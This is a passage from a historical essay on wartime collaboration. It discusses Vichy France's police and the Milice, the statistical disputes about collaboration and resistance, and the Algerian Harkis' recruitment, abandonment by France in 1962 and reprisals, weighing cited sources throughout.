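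Vichy's leaders were mostly fervent nationalists, yet they collaborated with Germany. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue that people connect nationalism to other political aims, and that the French Right's main aim in 1940 was to defeat the French Left. Expecting Germany to win the war, right-wing nationalists used the occupation to persecute their opponents at home. They could have fought on from the empire in 1940 or broken with Germany later, but did neither. Because the people who resisted were nationalists too, Kocher and colleagues conclude that nationalism cannot explain who collaborated and who resisted. They point instead to domestic political competition and how the war was going.

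Germany did not need Vichy's ministers to like Germans, because they shared some of its enemies, chiefly communists and foreign Jews. The ministers could arrest these people while telling themselves that they were governing France. Bousquet's bargain also kept the arrests in the hands of French police under French orders, which mattered to him.

Pétain's reputation probably helped. He had commanded at Verdun in 1916, and his name gave the regime a claim to obedience that no German general could have made. Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this effect in *Heroes and Villains*. The French army rotated its regiments through Verdun, and 53 per cent of the line regiments happened to serve there while Pétain was in direct command, from late February to the end of April. The towns that had raised those regiments had voted like other towns in 1914. Using a 1945 French intelligence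 file that lists 95,314 people as active collaborators, the economists found that the towns linked to Pétain at Verdun had produced about 7 per cent more collaborators than other towns. They found no such gap for towns whose regiments had reached Verdun just after Pétain's promotion or had served under him elsewhere.

Historians attacked both halves of the comparison, in a dispute that the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) reviewed in a post also titled *Heroes and villains*. They pointed out that the army had thoroughly mixed its regiments by the time of Verdun. Of the young infantrymen who enlisted through Châteauroux, in central France, and died by the end of 1916, only a tenth were in the town's own regiment when they died. The list of collaborators is also patchy. It includes only 9,403 of the perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 members of the fascist French Popular Party.

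The economists answered that mixing the regiments would blur the effect, so the true effect must be larger than 7 per cent. That would hold on average if the mixing were unrelated to later collaboration, but Gelman notes that chance or some other regional difference can more easily outweigh a weaker effect. He is more worried that the list of collaborators is so incomplete. If officials recorded 20 per cent of collaborators in one set of towns and 21.4 per cent in another, the second set would appear to have 7 per cent more even if people had behaved identically. Cagé and colleagues also found that the Verdun towns moved to the right in elections between the wars, and that finding does not depend on the list. I would give the election results some weight and the 7 per cent estimate very little.

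The list does give a sense of scale. It amounts to about one French person in 420 and covers members of fascist parties, men who joined German units or paramilitaries, and some business collaborators. But the occupier relied most on people who did not think of themselves as collaborators, and the list would probably leave out a Paris policeman who spent 16 July 1942 arresting families but belonged to no party.

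### Vichy's hunt for German spies

Vichy sometimes acted against Germany, though. Between 1940 and 1942, its counter-intelligence service arrested about 2,000 people for spying for the Germans. Kitson found this in French files that the Germans seized in 1943, Soviet troops later took to Moscow, and Russia returned in the 1990s.

The Germans had sent the spies because they did not trust their partner. They suspected Pétain of secretly dealing with the Allies, and they had some reason to, since the small army that the armistice allowed France was hiding weapons and training with forbidden equipment. By Bowles's account, they more than doubled their agents in southern France in the year after the armistice and placed some in the units that guarded Pétain. At least 80 per cent of those whom the French arrested were French citizens, so Germany was using some French collaborators to watch others.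 Some of these agents were Breton or Alsatian separatists, and others thought Vichy too soft on communism or had a grudge to settle. The most common motive was money, and the Germans paid between a few hundred and 30,000 francs for a tip.

The French police beat these agents, nearly drowned them and gave them electric shocks. The police had to release any German citizens whom the German authorities identified. The military courts tried only French and Italian nationals and recommended about a hundred death sentences. Bowles gives two figures for the executions, about twenty and about forty. The head of one of the secret services later said that the service had also quietly assassinated about fifty people.

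Kitson does not accept the later claim by some of the officers involved that they had been resisting all along. The officers disliked Germany and expected to fight it again one day, but they were protecting Vichy's right to police its own territory, and a Vichy with more authority could collaborate more effectively. They also arrested 177 British and Gaullist agents in 1941. Still, an occupier that rules through a state has to tolerate that state using its own police to pursue its own interests. Germany did so for more than two years because ruling through Vichy took so few German resources.

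### From the police to the Milice

From the middle of 1942 the arrangement became harder on French people, as Fritz Sauckel, who ran Germany's foreign labour programme, demanded workers for German factories. Laval first tried an exchange in which Germany would release one French prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who volunteered, but too few volunteered. In September 1942 Vichy gave itself the power to assign people to work, and in February 1943 it introduced the Service du travail obligatoire (STO), which conscripted young men born in 1920, 1921 and 1922 for work in Germany. More than 600,000 French workers went under these schemes. Tens of thousands of others hid, and some of them joined the maquis, the armed bands in the hills and forests.

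Germany's prospects worsened in the same months. On 8 November 1942 the Allies landed in French North Africa, and three days later German troops crossed the demarcation line and occupied the south. By the end of the month Vichy had lost its free zone, its army, its North African territories and its fleet, which left it little to bargain with. The last of the German Sixth Army surrendered at Stalingrad in February 1943.

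Both changes mattered to a gendarme in a country town. Until then his superiors had mostly sent him after communists and foreigners, whom many of his neighbours disliked or did not know. Now they wanted him to find his neighbours' sons. He also had to consider who would govern France in two years, since they would decide whether he kept his pension or stood trial. Many gendarmes searched farms slowly or sent word ahead that they were coming. Others went on making arrests until the end of the occupation.

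The number of Jews deported also fell, from about 42,000 in 1942 to about 17,000 in 1943. This was partly because people had learned to expect dawn arrests and had gone into hiding or fled to the Italian-occupied south-east. But Vichy's cooperation also shrank. In August 1943, a few weeks after Mussolini fell, Laval refused to sign a law stripping recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship, which would have exposed them to arrest on the old terms.

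In September 1943, when Italy left the war, the SS officer Alois Brunner went to Nice with a small German team. Perhaps 25,000 Jews lived in and around the city. Brunner used paid informers and men who stopped people in the street, but he had no card index of Jewish residents and little help from the French police. In about three months he sent some 1,800 people to Drancy, whereas the Paris police had earlier seized seven times as many in two days.

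Vichy founded the Milice française on 30 January 1943 because its police were unreliable. Laval headed it in name, but Joseph Darnand, a decorated veteran of both wars, ran it in practice. Despite its name, it was a national political force rather than a local militia. It claimed about 30,000 members, of whom perhaps half were active, so even on paper it was less than a third the size of the police. Its members were committed, however, and had local knowledge that the Germans lacked. A milicien from the next valley could hear that a farmer was buying too much bread, and resisters often feared him more than they feared a German patrol.

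The recruits' commitment varied, however. HistoryNet lists antisemites, fascists, anti-capitalists and criminals among them, along with a sizeable number who joined to avoid being sent to work in Germany. The same threat drove other men into the maquis, which the force hunted.

### Killings and reprisals

The Resistance killed its first milicien in Marseille in April 1943, and by late November it had killed about two dozen. These losses were small for the Milice's size, but the victims lived at home, often without weapons, and people in town knew their addresses. Killing a collaborator can frighten his colleagues or harden them, and these killings did both. Some members resigned, and recruits became harder to find. Darnand, whom Laval had kept short of arms, turned to the Germans for them. In August 1943 he accepted a rank in the Waffen-SS, and the Germans then began to arm his men.

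By early 1944 Darnand had replaced Bousquet as head of the police, and the Milice was operating in the north as well. That January Vichy set up courts-martial in which three men, usually miliciens, could sentence a captured resister to death with no appeal and have him shot the same day. Miliciens also tortured prisoners and murdered politicians of the old republic. The Resistance killed more miliciens in return, and sometimes their families. In April 1944 young resisters at Voiron, near Grenoble, shot the local Milice chief, his wife, his mother and his small children.

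Philippe Henriot was the regime's most effective speaker. He became its minister for information in January 1944 and broadcast twice a day. Many people who detested Vichy still listened. He told the French that the Allies were bombing their towns and that the Resistance was made up of bandits and communists. On 28 June 1944, three weeks after the Normandy landings, a Resistance group wearing Milice uniforms talked its way into the ministry in Paris where Henriot was sleeping and shot him dead.

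Miliciens took revenge for Henriot's killing in several towns, mostly on people who had nothing to do with it. At Rillieux, outside Lyon, the Milice officer Paul Touvier picked seven Jewish prisoners and had them shot against a cemetery wall the next morning. On 7 July miliciens took Georges Mandel, a Jewish former minister who had fiercely opposed the armistice, out of a Paris prison and murdered him in the forest of Fontainebleau. Neither killing could have stopped the men who shot Henriot, but the Milice expected to lose the war within months and was settling scores.

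The ordinary police, by contrast, turned against the Germans. In Paris they went on strike on 15 August 1944, after the Germans had begun disarming some of their colleagues in the suburbs. Four days later a couple of thousand policemen seized their own headquarters, from which the same force had run the round-up two years earlier, and began the rising that preceded the arrival of Allied troops. Miliciens had no similar chance to redeem themselves. Several thousand of them fled to Germany, some with their families, and the Germans put many of the younger men into a French division of the Waffen-SS.

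### The purge

Around the Liberation, resisters and angry crowds killed thousands of suspected collaborators without trial. The number has been politically disputed since 1944. Figures of 100,000 and more circulated after the war, largely among people who wanted to portray the Resistance as a mob. Robert Aron estimated 30,000 to 40,000. Government surveys in the years after the war found around 10,000, the figure the British historian Ian Ousby considered most accurate, according to HistoryNet. Historians who later counted department by department have tended to settle on 8,000 or 9,000. The low figures are much better supported because they rest on local counts, while the high ones rest on remarks and extrapolation.

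The victims included informers, mayors, black-market traders and people whose neighbours had private reasons to accuse them, as well as miliciens, so HistoryNet's claim that most of the dead were miliciens seems doubtful. Most of these killings happened before or during the fighting for a district, when the Resistance still had an enemy to fear, and relatively few happened afterwards.

The courts were slower and milder. They passed nearly 7,000 death sentences, more than half in absentia, and the state carried out fewer than 800. Darnand was among those shot. Touvier hid for decades before a French court convicted him in 1994 of crimes against humanity for the killings at Rillieux. In 1949 a court sentenced Bousquet, whose police had arrested far more people than the Milice did, to five years' loss of civic rights, but lifted the sentence immediately. He became a successful banker. Prosecutors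 charged him in 1991 over the deportations, but a gunman killed him in 1993, before the case reached trial.

A policeman deciding in 1943 whether to join the Milice could not have known all this, but he could guess that staying in the police would be easier to defend later. He could say that he had obeyed the lawful government and quietly helped a few people, whereas a milicien would have to explain why he had volunteered. Miliciens were more dependable for the occupier in 1944 because they could not easily change sides, and this also explains why so few people wanted the job.

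### Did Vichy reduce resistance?

Germany saved soldiers by ruling through Vichy, but it is harder to say whether it also faced less resistance as a result. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, treated the demarcation line between the German and Vichy zones as a natural experiment. If the Germans drew the line without regard to local conditions, communes (the smallest unit of French local government) just on either side of it should have differed only in who governed them, and any gap in resistance should come from that. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They attribute this to co-optation, arguing that groups the Germans gave power to had less reason to fight them and that violence was worse where excluded groups were strong.

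Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that railways explain the gap. Resisters blew up track, and their most valuable targets were the double-track railways that carried heavy military traffic. Near the demarcation line, most of these were on the German side. Within 20 kilometres of the line, communes in the German zone were on average 3.6 kilometres from the nearest double-track railway, compared with 11.7 kilometres for communes in the Vichy zone.

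Kocher and Monteiro reran the comparison on Ferwerda and Miller's sabotage figures, separating communes with such a railway from those without. The table gives their averages for the 20-kilometre band. The numbers of communes and the averages in the last row were calculated from their figures.

| Communes within 20 km of the line | German zone: communes | German zone: acts of sabotage per commune | Vichy zone: communes | Vichy zone: acts of sabotage per commune |
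|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 106 | 2.57 | 33 | 2.76 |
| Without one | 266 | 0.10 | 305 | 0.15 |
| All | 372 | 0.80 | 338 | 0.41 |

Overall, communes in the German zone had twice as much sabotage as those in the Vichy zone. But the Vichy side had slightly more both among communes with a double-track railway and among those without one. Neither of these smaller differences is statistically significant. The overall gap appears because sabotage was more common in communes with a double-track railway, and 28 per cent of communes on the German side had one, against 10 per cent on the Vichy side.

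Armed attacks on Germans and their helpers are a better measure of willingness to fight, since a resister can shoot a policeman anywhere. Using their own data, Kocher and Monteiro made eight comparisons of these attacks between the zones, holding railways constant. Only two of the differences were in the direction Ferwerda and Miller would predict, and none of the eight was statistically significant.

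Ferwerda and Miller defended their result in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*. Kocher and Monteiro's evidence is also limited, because few communes lie very close to the demarcation line, where a natural experiment of this kind is most convincing. Within five kilometres, only 31 communes had a double-track railway. Those on the German side had nearly 50% more sabotage than those on the Vichy side, but chance could easily produce such a difference in so small a group. Vichy's rule may have reduced resistance somewhat, but the data now provide little evidence that it did.

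Railways aside, the two zones differed less in who ruled them than the experiment requires. French police made the arrests of July 1942 in the German zone, and from November 1942 German troops stood on both sides of the line. Comparing Kocher and Monteiro's averages for sabotage before D-Day with the totals suggests that about two-thirds of the sabotage in railway communes came after the Allied landings, when the south had been under German occupation for a year and a half. By then, a comparison across the line could at most detect the lasting effects of two years of Vichy rule.

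Both sides of this dispute link resistance to the groups that Vichy excluded or persecuted. Ferwerda and Miller found the most violence where groups shut out of the regime were strong, and Kocher and colleagues concluded that the nationalists at Vichy had themselves fostered resistance by using the occupation to persecute the Left. The French police had been arresting Communists since before the armistice, and Communists went on to supply a large part of the armed Resistance. But they did not take up arms in earnest until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, a decision in which Vichy had no say.

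## The Harkis: why Algerians served France and what followed its withdrawal

Germany could rule France through French prefects and policemen because they already worked in every town. France had no such network in rural Algeria. Officials rarely visited many of the mountain villages, and most of the territory's million European settlers lived in the cities or on the coastal plains. When the FLN began its revolt on 1 November 1954, the French army had almost no local helpers and had to recruit them.

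### Five kinds of auxiliary

The army and the civil administration created five forces, with different employers and terms. The strength figures are for February 1961 and come from Moumen's *Les harkis (1954-2022)* (2022), and the pay and conditions are from Ageron. Pay is in old francs, 100 of which became one new franc in 1960.

| Force | Work | Terms | Strength, February 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
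| Mobile rural police (GMPR, later GMS) | Patrolled the countryside and lived in barracks | Contract, from 1,020 francs a day | 9,100 |
| Mokhaznis | Guarded the SAS, rural offices where army officers did the work of local government | Six-month contracts, from 820 francs a day | 19,450 |
| Harkis | Scouted, patrolled and fought beside an army unit | Hired by the day, 750 francs | 57,000 |
| Self-defence groups | Guarded their own villages | Mostly unpaid | 65,850, of whom 29,270 had weapons |
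| 'Assas | Guarded worksites | Full-time, on better terms than harkis | About 3,000 (end of 1961) |

The harkis had the worst terms of the paid forces. They bought their own food out of the 750 francs, and had no social security or family allowances. If a harki was wounded, the army treated the wound as an accident at work. In September 1961 the army reminded its officers that a harki was a day labourer and that they should tell him so when they hired him. The army did not offer contracts until the end of that year, the shortest lasting a month, and by February 1962 fewer than 14,000 men had one.

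The word *harka* comes from the Arabic for movement and originally meant a short expedition, which is what the first harkas were. In 1955 the ethnologist Jean Servier raised some in the Aurès mountains by playing on rivalries between clans. The army had 2,186 harkis in January 1957 and more than 10,000 by September. In August 1958 ministers let General Salan raise the number from 17,000 to 30,000, though he had asked for 48,000. Early in 1959 his successor, General Challe, obtained another 30,000. Chemins de mémoire's *The harkis, from Algeria to France* gives 63,000 harkis for January 1961. Moumen gives 57,000 for the following month, and Ageron's payroll figures for that winter are close to 60,000. Some army offices counted the men the budget allowed and others the men actually paid, so a gap of this size doesn't mean that thousands of men left in a few weeks.

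Between 200,000 and 250,000 Algerians probably served as auxiliaries at some point in the war. After independence, people also used the name harki for many Algerian conscripts, civil servants and councillors who had worked for France.

### A visible denial of the FLN's claim

The army had military reasons for hiring so many harkis. It was trying to hold the countryside with a dense grid of small posts, and it expected fewer conscripts from 1957 because few children had been born in France during the Second World War. Most of its conscripts also knew nothing of Algeria. But Hautreux (2006), in *L'engagement des harkis (1954-1962)*, argues that politics mattered more. The FLN claimed to speak for all Algerian Muslims. Every Muslim in French uniform was evidence against that claim, and the general staff wanted the world to see as many as possible. Commanders also hoped that a harki's relatives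 would follow him to the French side, and their quarterly reports on the harkas had a section for the psychological results.

Challe wanted to go further and build a "party of France" out of the auxiliaries, with a network in each village to match the FLN's. Ageron found that the self-defence groups, which were supposed to be its base, were of little use. The staff credited them with killing ten rebels in one year, and some villagers told officers openly that they had accepted the weapons out of fear and would not fire on the insurgents. The auxiliaries did loosen the FLN's hold on a good many villages, but they never became a political movement.

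The army inflated the numbers, as one would expect if the main purpose was display. In November 1959 de Gaulle adopted the staff's figure of 180,000 Muslims fighting on the French side. Officers then boasted that six and a half times as many Algerians were fighting for France as against it inside Algeria, where they put the FLN's strength at 28,000. The staff's own personnel office could account for only about 118,000 regulars and armed auxiliaries, which makes the ratio a little over four to one. Even that total included conscripts, so it doesn't show how many Algerians volunteered to fight for France.

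The army also avoided making the auxiliaries look like an Algerian army. In 1957 civilian officials suggested renaming the harkas "Algerian counter-guerrilla" units. Salan refused because the name would concede that an Algerian nation existed. French officers and sergeants commanded the harkas, and the army locked or chained up many harkas' rifles between operations. Each harka was supposed to have a French sergeant from military security, and some of the men were paid informers. A battalion commander reported in 1960 that his harkis resented having to hand in their weapons and sleep unprotected in the village while the French soldiers locked themselves into their post.

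### Why they joined

Poverty was the most common reason Algerians served France. The countryside had too little work even before the war began in 1954, and the war made things much worse. By 1959 the French army had moved some two million Algerians off their land and into camps to keep them away from the insurgents. People who had lost their fields and flocks depended on whoever could feed them (Evans, 2016, *Reprisal violence and the Harkis in French Algeria, 1962*), and the army knew it could recruit with food and money. In 1956 Ahmed Kerchouche, a 29-year-old with three small children, joined what he thought was the local police. His unit sent him to Kabylia, where he gradually realised he was fighting a war.

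A harki who worked every day could make about 25,000 old francs a month, enough to keep a family. French second lieutenants, who earned 75,000, grumbled about it. Officers who reported on morale described their harkis as farm labourers thinking about the next day's meal, and the harkis often said much the same. "We are workers and nothing more," some said in October 1960. They complained about the price of their rations and talked of going on strike.

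The army also forced some Algerians to join. It captured Saïd Ferdi when he was about thirteen and threatened to torture his father unless he worked for the French. Some captured insurgents joined under threat of death. Officers drove prospective recruits through their own village in a military vehicle so that FLN supporters would see them and they could no longer safely stay neutral. Nobody counted these cases, and the officers responsible did not want to report them.

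Other men joined because the FLN had killed a relative or seemed likely to kill them. French police intelligence thought that most recruits to the rural police had been wronged by the insurgents. Mohammed Harbi, a former FLN official who became a historian, accepts that the movement's brutality helped cause the 1957 jump in harki numbers. Harkis stress this motive in their memoirs, and they had good reason to do so after the war, but Harbi's agreement carries considerable weight because he had been on the other side.

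Family and village loyalties brought whole groups into French service. The Touaba clan in the Aurès supplied about a third of the harkis in the surrounding military zone. In the Ouarsenis mountains, the landowner Bachaga Boualam, later vice-president of the French National Assembly, persuaded his tribe, the Beni Boudouane, that a French victory would benefit them. Men there needed an excuse for not joining. Some harkis used their position against rival clans, and French officers in Kabylia noticed that the harkis were harshest with personal enemies.

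Conviction was the rarest motive for serving. Ageron concluded from the army's archives that only a small minority served out of French patriotism, mainly veterans of earlier French wars, and Moumen adds that part of the French-educated elite did too. Neither historian gives percentages for the different motives. Ageron thinks it would be pointless, and he is probably right, since a man who was hungry, whose cousin the FLN had killed and whose clan leader was recruiting did not need to decide which of these was his real reason for joining.

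### The comparison with Greece

In *Ethnic Defection in Civil War* (2008), Kalyvas asks why people join an organisation hostile to their own ethnic group. In his account, the best predictors are which side controls the territory and how much violence the insurgents have already committed there. He also stresses demand for collaborators, who appear in large numbers when an organisation sets out to recruit them and has the means, whatever people thought at the start of the war.

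German-occupied Greece fits this pattern quite well. In April 1943 the collaborationist government of Ioannis Rallis authorised battalions to fight the left-wing resistance. In the Argolid, a district of the Peloponnese that Kalyvas studied village by village, recruits came especially from places the Germans firmly controlled and places where the insurgents had already killed people. The insurgents may have targeted villages that were likely to collaborate anyway, in which case the killings would reflect a village's leanings more than cause them. But the insurgents' violence depended mostly on whether they held the area, which depended largely on geography.

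Algeria matches the account in several respects. The number of harkis rose when ministers approved the money, and after FLN killings men joined to protect themselves or avenge relatives. But the timing differed from Greece. The Greek units spread to new towns between December 1943 and June 1944, when Germany was visibly losing. Their members had local enemies who would still be there after the Germans left, and a German rifle gave them some protection for the moment. Algerians, by contrast, left French service in growing numbers once they expected France to withdraw. Some had joined mainly for a wage, and others believed they could still make peace with the winning side.

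Rivalry among insurgents also produced recruits. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Staniland, 2012) developed this explanation from Iraq, where lethal competition pushed some insurgent factions towards the government's side. In Algeria, Mohammed Bellounis, a follower of the older nationalist leader Messali Hadj, was at war with the FLN, and France paid his force of about 3,500 men. He still considered himself a nationalist, and in 1958 he turned against the French, who killed him that July. They accepted 248 of his soldiers as harkis, but most of the rest went back to fighting France. The French had also armed a false resistance group under a former nationalist known as Kobus. In April 1958 his men discovered that he was working for the French and killed him, and nearly all of them went over to the FLN with their weapons.

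### Serving both sides

The army recorded few desertions among its auxiliaries for most of the war. Its personnel office counted 485 in 1959, 430 in 1960 and 724 in 1961, out of roughly 100,000 armed men. The intelligence office counted fewer than half as many. For the first three months of 1962, the two offices recorded almost the same number, 865 and 872 respectively. By the personnel office's figures, auxiliaries were deserting about eight times as fast in early 1962 as in 1960.

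The earlier figures make the men look more loyal than they were. An officer who suspected a harki could stop employing him before he deserted. In one area of southern Kabylia in 1959, the army dismissed 200 men from a unit of 450 because it thought they were working with the FLN. Neither men who were dismissed nor men who resigned counted as deserters.

Military security believed that most harkas had been paying dues to the FLN since 1958 or 1959. Dues in 1959 were 30 to 75 new francs, or four to ten days' pay. In 1961 its officers uncovered 322 cases of collusion involving 1,014 auxiliaries and soldiers. Even in Commando Georges, an elite unit with many former insurgents, men thought completely reliable were found to be passing weapons and uniforms to the enemy. Captured insurgents said that harkis sometimes pretended not to see them, and that when the two groups met by accident they avoided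 each other. Evans cites an estimate by Michel Roux that about 40 per cent of recruits helped the FLN in some way. Nobody can check that estimate, but the security files show that such help was common.

A harki who paid dues to the FLN kept his wage and bought some protection against the day when it might govern his village. That day looked closer after September 1959, when de Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination, and closer still in 1961, when France opened talks with the FLN and stopped its offensive operations. Civilians began to throw stones at harkis, and children drew a finger across their throats as they passed. From as early as May 1960, officers regarded some group desertions as normal, because previously loyal men wanted to clear their names while they could.

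### Spring 1962

France and the FLN signed the Évian agreements on 18 March 1962, and the ceasefire began the next day. The agreements promised that nobody would suffer for what they had done in the war before the ceasefire, and ruled out individual and collective violence, but had no clause specifically on the harkis.

A decree of 20 March let the harkis enlist in the regular army, leave with a bonus, or sign a six-month civilian contract while they decided. Ageron found the answers of 28,395 men. Of these, 23,415 (about 82 per cent) took the bonus, 3,233 (11 per cent) took the six-month contract and 1,747 (6 per cent) enlisted. He takes this to mean that most had never thought of themselves as French soldiers. He may be right, but Moumen points out that the government circulated the offer narrowly and designed the payments to keep people from leaving for France. The FLN was also telling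 harkis that it would forgive them. Its commanders in western Algeria issued a reassuring tract in April, but in a secret directive of 10 April they told their men to win the harkis over provisionally and leave the final judgement until after independence.

The army meanwhile took back its weapons. Harkis who deserted usually brought a rifle to the FLN, and some officers feared a mutiny, so they occasionally used tricks to disarm their men. A disarmed harki went home to a village where everyone knew what he had done. Ahmed Kerchouche heard a local FLN leader tell the Beni Boudouane that the new state would forgive them, but if it were up to him he would kill them all. Kerchouche began preparing to leave for France.

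The government planned to bring over only those in real danger, at first about 5,000 people including families, and later about 10,000. Some SAS officers thought this far too few and moved their men through private networks. Early in May about 90 former auxiliaries and relatives landed at Marseille without permission. On 12 May Louis Joxe, the minister for Algerian affairs, sent a telegram ordering officials to find and punish the organisers and, as a rule, to send back any auxiliaries who arrived outside the official plan. He acknowledged that people would see this as abandoning loyal men and asked for no publicity, but the newspapers had the telegram within two weeks.

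Ministers said that the OAS, the secret army of officers and settlers then carrying out bombings and murders to keep Algeria French, might recruit harkis in France. They had some reason to worry, since the OAS had tried to win harkis over, though with almost no success. Evans gives more weight to de Gaulle's belief that Muslims could not become French in large numbers. On 3 April de Gaulle told ministers that the auxiliaries had been useless and that France should get rid of them quickly. In July he told the cabinet that Muslims who came to France would be refugees, since they were not returning to the land of their fathers. He was not consistent. Ageron (2000) notes in *Le « drame des Harkis »* that when the minister for repatriation presented his small quota of harkis at the end of May, de Gaulle asked whether it was not rather tight.

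### The reprisals

The killings were mostly isolated until independence in early July. They then spread, first in the east and in Kabylia, and by late July mobs and local FLN units were torturing and executing former auxiliaries in public, sometimes after improvised trials. The violence eased in September, resumed in mid-October with the new national army taking part, and died down in the first half of 1963. The new authorities also held thousands of men in camps and sent some of them to clear the minefields that the French had laid along the borders.

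Some of the killers were settling private scores, and others had served France until a few months before. Evans notes that harkis who had deserted at the last moment had a strong reason to show their new loyalty. The Évian amnesty may also have done harm. Algeria's justice minister, Amar Bentoumi, privately told a magistrate that the government should have tried the collaborators, but that Évian prevented it, so it had closed its eyes to popular revenge. He was excusing his own government, which had allowed its soldiers to join in. Still, Algeria never held trials like those of French collaborators after 1944, which had moved some of the punishment from crowds to courts.

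French troops remained in Algeria until 1964 and could in principle have protected people. In August 1962 their commander, General de Brébisson, forbade units to go out and search for harkis. Anyone who reached a French post could stay, and officers sometimes broke the order and fetched people by truck or helicopter. On 19 September the prime minister, Georges Pompidou, ordered the transfer to France of the families sheltering in the army's camps. France also protested to Algiers and threatened to cut its aid. The Algerian government answered that it could not prevent popular reprisals. Algeria freed the last of its prisoners around 1970.

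Some 85,000 former auxiliaries and relatives reached France, roughly half of them with the army's help. About nine in ten of the men who had served stayed in Algeria, many because they had no choice.

### How many died

The estimates differ by a factor of fifteen.

| Estimate | Who made or adopted it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred by mid-August 1962 | General de Brébisson | Cases the French army considered certain |
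| More than 10,000 by 1 November 1962 | Jean Lacouture in *Le Monde* | A staff officer, in confidence |
| 10,000–25,000 | Benjamin Stora | Historian's estimate |
| 30,000 | Gilbert Meynier | Historian's estimate |
| 55,000–75,000 | General Maurice Faivre | Historian's estimate |
| 72,000–108,000 | Jean-Marie Robert, former sub-prefect of Akbou | 1,000 to 1,500 deaths in each of 72 districts |
| 150,000 | A paratroopers' association in 1963, later harki associations | About 2,000 deaths in each of 72 districts, rounded up |

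Both of the highest figures go back to a report on one district. Robert, formerly the senior French official at Akbou, in Kabylia, reported in 1963 about 745 killings there between late July and the end of December. He thought the real number was nearer 1,000 and assumed that other districts had seen about as many. According to Ageron, the paratroopers' association then took the higher numbers Robert had heard for other districts and multiplied those.

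Akbou had about 110,000 people, close to the average for a district, but it had seen unusually hard fighting, and the reprisals were worst in the east of the country. Multiplying its deaths by 72 therefore almost certainly gives too high a total. About a third of the people executed there were councillors and other civilians who had never been auxiliaries. Even if the whole country had been as violent as Akbou, the 745 deaths that Robert could list would imply about 54,000 dead, some 36,000 of them former auxiliaries. If the total were 150,000, with the same proportion of former auxiliaries, around half of all the auxiliaries who stayed in Algeria would have been killed. That is hard to reconcile with Moumen's account of the tens or hundreds of thousands who survived.

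The low figures have problems too. Lacouture's stops on 1 November, in the middle of the second wave, and the French army saw less and less of the country as it withdrew to its bases. In early October Brébisson admitted that he knew almost nothing about what was happening in much of Algeria. Moumen thinks Algerian archives and local studies could still narrow the range. Until then, a number in the low tens of thousands seems easier to defend than either end of the range.

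People have also had political reasons to prefer high or low estimates of how many harkis were killed. Critics of de Gaulle, and later the harki associations, cited 150,000 deaths as proof of a betrayal, while Algerian officials have spoken of limited score-settling.

### A promise that France had reason to break

French officers had told the harkis that Algeria would never pass to the FLN, and many of the officers believed it. Their sincerity did not help much, because a later French government would have to keep the promise. This is an example of the commitment problem, the difficulty of believing a promise that the promiser will later have reason to break.

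Let $b$ be what the occupier gains by protecting a recruit and $c$ what the protection costs. The occupier keeps its promise while

$$b > c$$

During the war $b$ is large, because other men will refuse to enlist if the FLN murders a harki whom the army failed to guard. The cost $c$ is fairly small, since the soldiers are there anyway. When the occupier decides to leave, it needs no more recruits, so $b$ falls almost to nothing. Meanwhile $c$ rises, because protection now means ships, housing and jobs in the occupier's own country, and perhaps a quarrel with the new government. The inequality reverses just when the recruit most needs the promise. He has already served and has nothing left to bargain with, especially if he has handed in his rifle.

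A recruit can foresee being abandoned, and the FLN made sure that harkis did. In November 1958 Colonel Amirouche, its commander in Kabylia, wrote to a harki leader that France would abandon him "like a blind man in the middle of the desert". A year later General Olié, who commanded the French army in eastern Algeria, warned Challe that the auxiliaries would desert France at the first sign of hesitation, as others had done in Morocco. The dues that harkis paid to the FLN suggest that many expected France to abandon them.

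Many harkis took the discharge bonus in March 1962 and went home. Ageron argues that they trusted the FLN's word and did not want to leave their country, and that when they changed their minds France took them in, though too late. This is partly right, but the FLN had little reason to keep its word. Offering a pardon made sense while tens of thousands of harkis had weapons and might fight on or join the OAS. Once the French had disarmed them, the FLN gained little by honoring it, and the leaders who had negotiated at Évian had little control over the villages. Harkis that spring had to choose between two weak promises. They could see that France was failing to keep its promise, while the FLN's looked more reliable until July.

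An occupier can strengthen its promise by giving recruits something it cannot easily take back. The few harkis who enlisted in the regular army did get to France with their families. If France had offered all harkis army contracts or secure citizenship in 1957, it would have been harder to leave them behind in 1962. France hired them by the day partly to avoid such commitments. An order of 21 July 1962 even made citizenship harder to keep by requiring Algerian Muslims who wanted to remain French to make a declaration on French soil, which a man hiding in the Aurès could hardly do.

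An occupier that expects to need local allies in another war may also keep its word to protect its reputation. By 1962 France was giving up its empire and probably cared less about this than it would have in 1950. Personal honour counted for more. The officers who smuggled their men to Marseille had made promises to people they knew, and some of them resigned to avoid disobeying orders. But they could move only a limited number of families. The Sons of Iraq later faced the same problem as the harkis when American commanders handed them over to a government that distrusted them.

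### Recognition since 2021

In France the government put many of the families into military camps. About 22,000 people passed through Rivesaltes, near the Spanish border, where some spent the winter of 1962 in tents and many infants died. Most families moved on within months. The government sent those it considered impossible to place, including invalids and widows, to camps at Bias and Saint-Maurice-l'Ardoise. The minister responsible called these people "waste". They lived in the camps under close supervision until 1975, when their children revolted.

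Presidents Sarkozy and Hollande both acknowledged that France had abandoned the harkis. On 20 September 2021 Emmanuel Macron went further, asking them for forgiveness and promising a compensation law, which parliament passed on 23 February 2022. In the law, the French state accepted responsibility for the undignified conditions in which it had received and housed the harkis and their families. It compensated people who had lived in the camps or in the forest hamlets the state had built for harki families. They received 2,000 euros for a stay of under three months, 3,000 for up to a year, and 1,000 more for each further year. Some harki associations opposed the law as inadequate. It excluded the roughly 40,000 people who had come to France without passing through the camps, and it paid nothing for what had happened in Algeria.

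In April 2024, in *Tamazount and Others v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of several people who had grown up in the Bias camp. It found that their living conditions had been degrading, and that the camp's administrators had opened residents' mail and used their welfare benefits to run the camp. The court considered 4,000 euros for each year in the camp reasonable compensation. At that rate, ten years at Bias would come to 40,000 euros, compared with 12,000 under the 2022 law.

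The applicants had also complained that France failed to protect the harkis in Algeria and bring them over. French courts had refused to consider this complaint, ruling that it concerned the government's conduct of foreign relations, which judges do not review. The European court held that the refusal did not violate the applicants' right to a court.

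## The Sons of Iraq: paying former insurgents

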